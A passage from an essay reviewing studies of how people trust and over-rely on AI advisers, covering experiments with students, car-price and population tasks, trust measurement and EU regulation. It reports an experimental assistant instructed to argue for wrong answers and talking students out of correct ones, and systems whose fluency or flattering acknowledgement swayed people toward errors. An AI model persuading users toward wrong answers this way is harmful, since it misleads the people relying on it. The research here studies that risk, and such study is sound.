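Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much students relied on it. With feedback, students relied less on the assistant that had been wrong, but 61 per cent still took its advice. There were only two possible answers, so a student who had noticed the pattern should have chosen the one it didn't recommend.

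These figures are high partly because each student had felt unsure about the fifth question. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers chose for each student a question that the student had answered correctly and confidently, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it talked 67 per cent of students out of the right answer if its record was good and 21 per cent if its record was bad. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

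In the students' first conversations across the first two experiments, the assistant persuaded 84 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. Their own knowledge helped them resist some bad arguments, but without feedback they did not become warier of the assistant that kept making them.

A recruiter may use the same tool for years rather than for four conversations, but the extra experience will help her only if she finds out about the tool's mistakes. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learned to correct for an AI system's misleading confidence scores, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy, but they got immediate feedback on every judgement. A recruiter's position is closer to that of the students without feedback, unless someone rereads a sample of the rejected CVs.

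### Fluency, explanations and apparent understanding

Some features of a system make people follow it more without making it more accurate. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant persuaded 42 per cent of students to accept a wrong answer when it could argue for the answer in conversation, but only 17 per cent when it just stated it.

Explanations might help people spot an AI system's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, or both.

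| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information improved decisions, but only because participants followed the system more often and the system was right more often than they were. They did not get better at telling its good advice from its bad, and they would have done even better by accepting every recommendation. Across the groups, explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice and had no clear effect on how they treated wrong advice. Separate verdicts made people more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice.

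The separate verdicts had this effect only when they agreed. In these cases, participants who could see the agreement overrode 25.0 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while those who couldn't see it overrode 37.5 per cent. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. The result for wrong advice comes from only eight cars, but it is a reason to be cautious about a ranking tool that shows matching scores for a nurse's CV and her cover letter.

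Apparent social understanding has a similar effect. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults which country in each of six pairs had the larger population. After each answer, an AI system recommended the other country. For about half the participants, it first acknowledged their perspective and said their choice was understandable. This raised the share who switched to a right answer from 26.3 to 39.4 per cent, and the share who switched to a wrong one from 24.2 to 32.3 per cent.

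Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time. If both groups started at that level, these rates imply that about 58 per cent of final answers were right in each, even though the friendlier system changed more minds. The friendlier messages were also longer and more personal, so it is unclear which feature mattered. Because the system always disagreed with the participant, its advice was wrong exactly when the participant had been right, so the experiment could not test how people respond to a system's accuracy alone.

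### Ratings, behaviour and the quality of the evidence

People's questionnaire answers about an AI system can differ from how they behave with it. In the experiment without feedback, students rated the assistant that had always been right as making fewer errors than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they took advice from both equally often. A researcher who had only the questionnaire might have concluded that the students' trust partly matched the assistants' reliability.

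Students were also poor at telling why an assistant was wrong. In the experiment with feedback, students whose assistant was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer (5.9). In fact, it had been instructed to do so. A recruiter who notices that a tool often fails may similarly be unable to tell whether it is incompetent or misaligned.

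It is unclear what a rating of trust measures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), for each of fifteen AI predictions, participants rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Other researchers instead count how often people follow a system's advice. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that this is a common measure of both trust and reliance, although the two are different concepts. A recruiter with 800 CVs to review in one afternoon could score as trusting a tool completely, even if they followed its advice only because they lacked time to check it.

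Reviews of the field give further reasons for caution. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were novices, and seven studies used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance, which makes their results hard to compare. Attempts to make reliance more appropriate helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Making people think harder before they accepted advice tended to help, while several kinds of explanation made no difference. Mishra and colleagues cite a larger review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone.

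### Trust in regulators and the acceptance of risk

EU policy assumes that if AI is trustworthy, people will trust it and therefore use it. In its 2020 White Paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", as Laux and colleagues note. But most people never test an AI system themselves. Their trust may depend on whether they trust the institutions that regulate it.

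Laux and colleagues draw on older research into technological risks by Poortinga and Pidgeon and by Eiser and colleagues. People who trust the institutions that manage a risk also tend to find the risk acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. Suppose a survey finds that nurses who trust the AI regulator are more willing to accept ranking tools. They might accept the tools because they assume the regulator has dealt with the dangers. Or they might like getting a quick answer to their applications, and therefore think well of both the tools and the regulator. Either explanation would fit the survey result. To test which is right, a researcher could show some nurses a report of a serious failure by the regulator and see whether they became less willing to accept the tools.

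If trust in regulators comes first, the AI Act can encourage the use of AI only if people trust the Act and those who enforce it, and a scandal at one authority could turn people against good tools. If acceptance comes first, a CE marking will probably matter less than what people experience and hear about AI. Either way, the surveys measure only whether people find a risk acceptable. Nurses could accept a tool because they have never heard that it misreads foreign diplomas, so their acceptance would not show that its provider had judged the risk correctly.

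There are other reasons to doubt that trustworthy AI will be trusted. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 papers on healthcare, notes that a system can meet every official criterion and still not win people's trust, for instance because its recommendations conflict with a doctor's intuition. People may also trust a system that meets none of the criteria. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust started high and fell only when students saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, people followed the advice of AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and that of human advisers 65 per cent of the time. A law that aimed only to increase trust could make over-reliance worse.

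There is some evidence that trust leads to use. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which differences in social trust between countries accounted for over 64 per cent of the variation in internet adoption. However, social trust is trust in other people, not in the internet, and richer countries may simply have more social trust and more internet use. AI also became widely used before the Act's requirements for high-risk systems applied to anything. According to a study that Jones and colleagues cite, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week in 2025. This does not show that they trusted it, since people also use things just because they are convenient.

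### What such findings show about trustworthiness

These experiments can test claims about what helps people rely on AI well. They suggest that telling people how reliable a system is will not be enough on its own, because people also respond to fluency, agreement and friendliness. They also show that people's trust in a system is poor evidence that it is trustworthy.

These studies cannot settle whether trustworthiness *is* reliability, because most of them assume an answer. Lee and See's diagram of calibrated trust labels one axis "Automation capability (trustworthiness)", and the experiments treat advice as deserving reliance when it is correct. Lee and See give a broader account of what people base their trust on, which includes a machine's performance, how it works and the purpose its designers built it for. But people may care about a machine's purpose without being right to, just as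 they may respond to friendliness without friendly systems deserving more trust.

The near-identical ratings of trustworthiness and accuracy suggest that people judging a single prediction use "trustworthy" to mean little more than "probably right". They might not call a tool trustworthy just because it accurately predicts which nurses a biased manager would reject.

Benk and Sokol add that calibration research needs a known right answer. Researchers can look up a country's population, and Mishra and colleagues had three car experts judge each price. Hiring decisions have no comparable answer to check against. If managers had passed over older nurses and a researcher treated their choices as the right answers, a recruiter who overrode a hiring tool to interview older nurses would count as under-relying on it. Piehl and colleagues complain that papers on "appropriate" trust do not address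 who decides what is appropriate.

Like Ferrario's account of trust, the experiments concern people who can choose whether to follow a system's advice. For an applicant, better calibrated trust might affect whether she applies or whether she complains if the hospital turns her down, but the researchers did not measure either.
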